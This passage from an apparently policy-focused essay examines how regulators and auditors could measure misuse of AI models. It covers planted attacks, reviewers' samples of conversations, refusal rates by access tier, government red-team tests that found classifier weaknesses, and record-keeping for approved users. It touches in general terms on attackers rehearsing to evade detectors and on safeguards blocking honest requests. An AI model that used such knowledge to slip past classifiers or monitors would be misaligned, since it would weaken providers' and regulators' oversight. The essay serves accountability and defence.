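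A similar audit of an AI provider would require access to its classifiers and thresholds. Publishing them would let attackers test attacks privately, so the auditor would have to keep them confidential and publish only the findings. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers to demand documents from makers of general-purpose models and to evaluate the models. In principle, those powers could support such an audit.

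### Measuring misuse that nobody reports

The European fraud limits work because customers report thefts that the bank's own system missed, but most misuse of AI never gets reported to the provider.

If regulators limited confirmed misuse in the same way, they could punish the most careful provider. Suppose two providers each have 1,000 malicious conversations per million. One investigates thoroughly and confirms 400, while the other barely looks and confirms 20. Their reported rates are 0.04% and 0.002%. Only the first provider would exceed a limit of 0.01%, though both have the same rate of misuse.

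An auditor could avoid this by having experts read randomly chosen conversations, including those that the classifiers passed. But serious misuse is probably so rare that the sample would have to be huge. If one conversation in 10,000 is malicious, a sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. If the reviewers find three in a sample that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.006% to 0.09%.

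The reviewers would also have to recognise misuse. Two careful reviewers could agree completely on what a request for the React attack code says and still not know whether anyone misused the answer.

Planted attacks avoid part of this problem because the auditor knows which requests are malicious. Suppose the auditor hides 500 attacks in ordinary traffic and the provider stops 450. The provider's detection rate for attacks of this type is about 90%, with a margin of error of roughly three percentage points. If the provider has also confirmed 900 real attacks, the auditor might estimate that there were about 1,000 real attacks and that 100 got through.

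That conclusion depends on real attackers being as easy to catch as the planted ones. In the Italian bank experiment, one detector's catch rate fell from 96% to about 40% when the attacker rehearsed. If the provider catches only 40% of real attacks, its 900 confirmed cases imply 2,250 attacks, of which it missed 1,350.

A simple count also gives every case equal weight. A bank can add up stolen euros, so a large theft affects its fraud rate more than a small one. AI providers have no agreed unit for comparing 1,000 phishing emails with one useful answer about a dangerous pathogen. A provider could lower its misuse rate by stopping many minor offences while missing the only serious case.

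For now, regulators could limit how many planted attacks get past a provider's safeguards and, separately, how many honest requests those safeguards block. Both can be measured, but the public couldn't tell from them how much harm the provider's models contribute to, so it would be misleading to call either one a misuse rate.

### What AI companies report and whom they let in

When AI companies release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a report that includes safety test results. It typically gives refusal rates for sets of harmful and harmless requests. To audit a refusal policy that varies with context, an outsider needs these rates for each access tier, because an average over all users can hide a tier that is much too strict or too lax.

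OpenAI's Daybreak tests compare access tiers and provide useful evidence that Red allows far more than Blue. They don't measure how many approved users are dishonest or how often the safeguards interrupt ordinary work. An outsider would need the same requests and Red access to repeat the whole comparison.

Government institutes can see more. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described tests by the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic gave the testers versions of its systems with different levels of protection and let them see the classifiers' scores. The testers found weaknesses, and both companies changed their safeguards in response. The tests were voluntary for the companies.

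Davies and colleagues at the UK institute were exempt from account bans. A university researcher without that exemption would probably have lost their account long before finishing the experiment. But the exemption meant that the experiment couldn't measure how quickly the companies would have stopped a real attacker.

An institute that breaks a safeguard such as a classifier learns that misuse is possible, but not whether anyone has used the same method to cause harm. An auditor needs records of real use to find that out.

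### Records of trusted users

Anthropic's rule of retaining data from users in its Cyber Verification Program is sensible, since these users get help that the safeguards would otherwise block. If police later trace an attack to an approved account, the company may be able to use this data to work out what its model contributed and whether the monitoring should have detected the attack.

An organisation that already has an exemption from retention for Fable or Mythos models can use every model in the programme for internal work without Anthropic storing the data. A company that handles confidential material may have good reason to ask for an exemption. But if Anthropic later suspects misuse, neither it nor an auditor who relies on its records will have the conversations.

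Anthropic also plans a system that would let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. This could protect their secrets while preserving the evidence. An auditor would need access to both the customer's storage and the provider's records, and would have to establish that nobody had altered or deleted anything. Banks have a simpler arrangement because the payment company itself must record and monitor the fraud figures.

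To fully explain the decision, an auditor with complete logs would still need the application, the evidence behind it and the settings in force when the model answered. Without these, the auditor might see that a tester received attack code but be unable to tell whether the tester's tier allowed it.

Anthropic asks in-house red teams for evidence of their organisation's security programme, and it accepts independent assessments such as an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 Type II report. These show that an outsider has examined how the organisation manages security, but not that its staff use the model only for authorised tests. A careful review of applicants, even one involving the US government, is also not an audit of what they do after approval.

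### What outsiders still can't check

Without a provider's internal records, outsiders can't verify several basic facts:

- how many honest requests the classifiers block in each tier during ordinary use
- how many approved users have misused their access, and how long it took to detect them
- how many applicants the provider has rejected, and whether similar applicants got the same decision
- whether a change in refusals came from the model, a classifier, a threshold or the account's settings

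Some of these figures could be published without helping attackers much. The number of rejected applicants, for instance, would not show anyone how to forge a document. A list of recent threshold changes would help an attacker more, but an auditor bound by confidentiality could see it.

Applicants are perhaps the easiest group to overlook. Anthropic can review, narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A researcher who loses access can describe their own case but can't compare it with the cases of people who kept access. An auditor would need the files on both groups to find out whether the provider treated them consistently.
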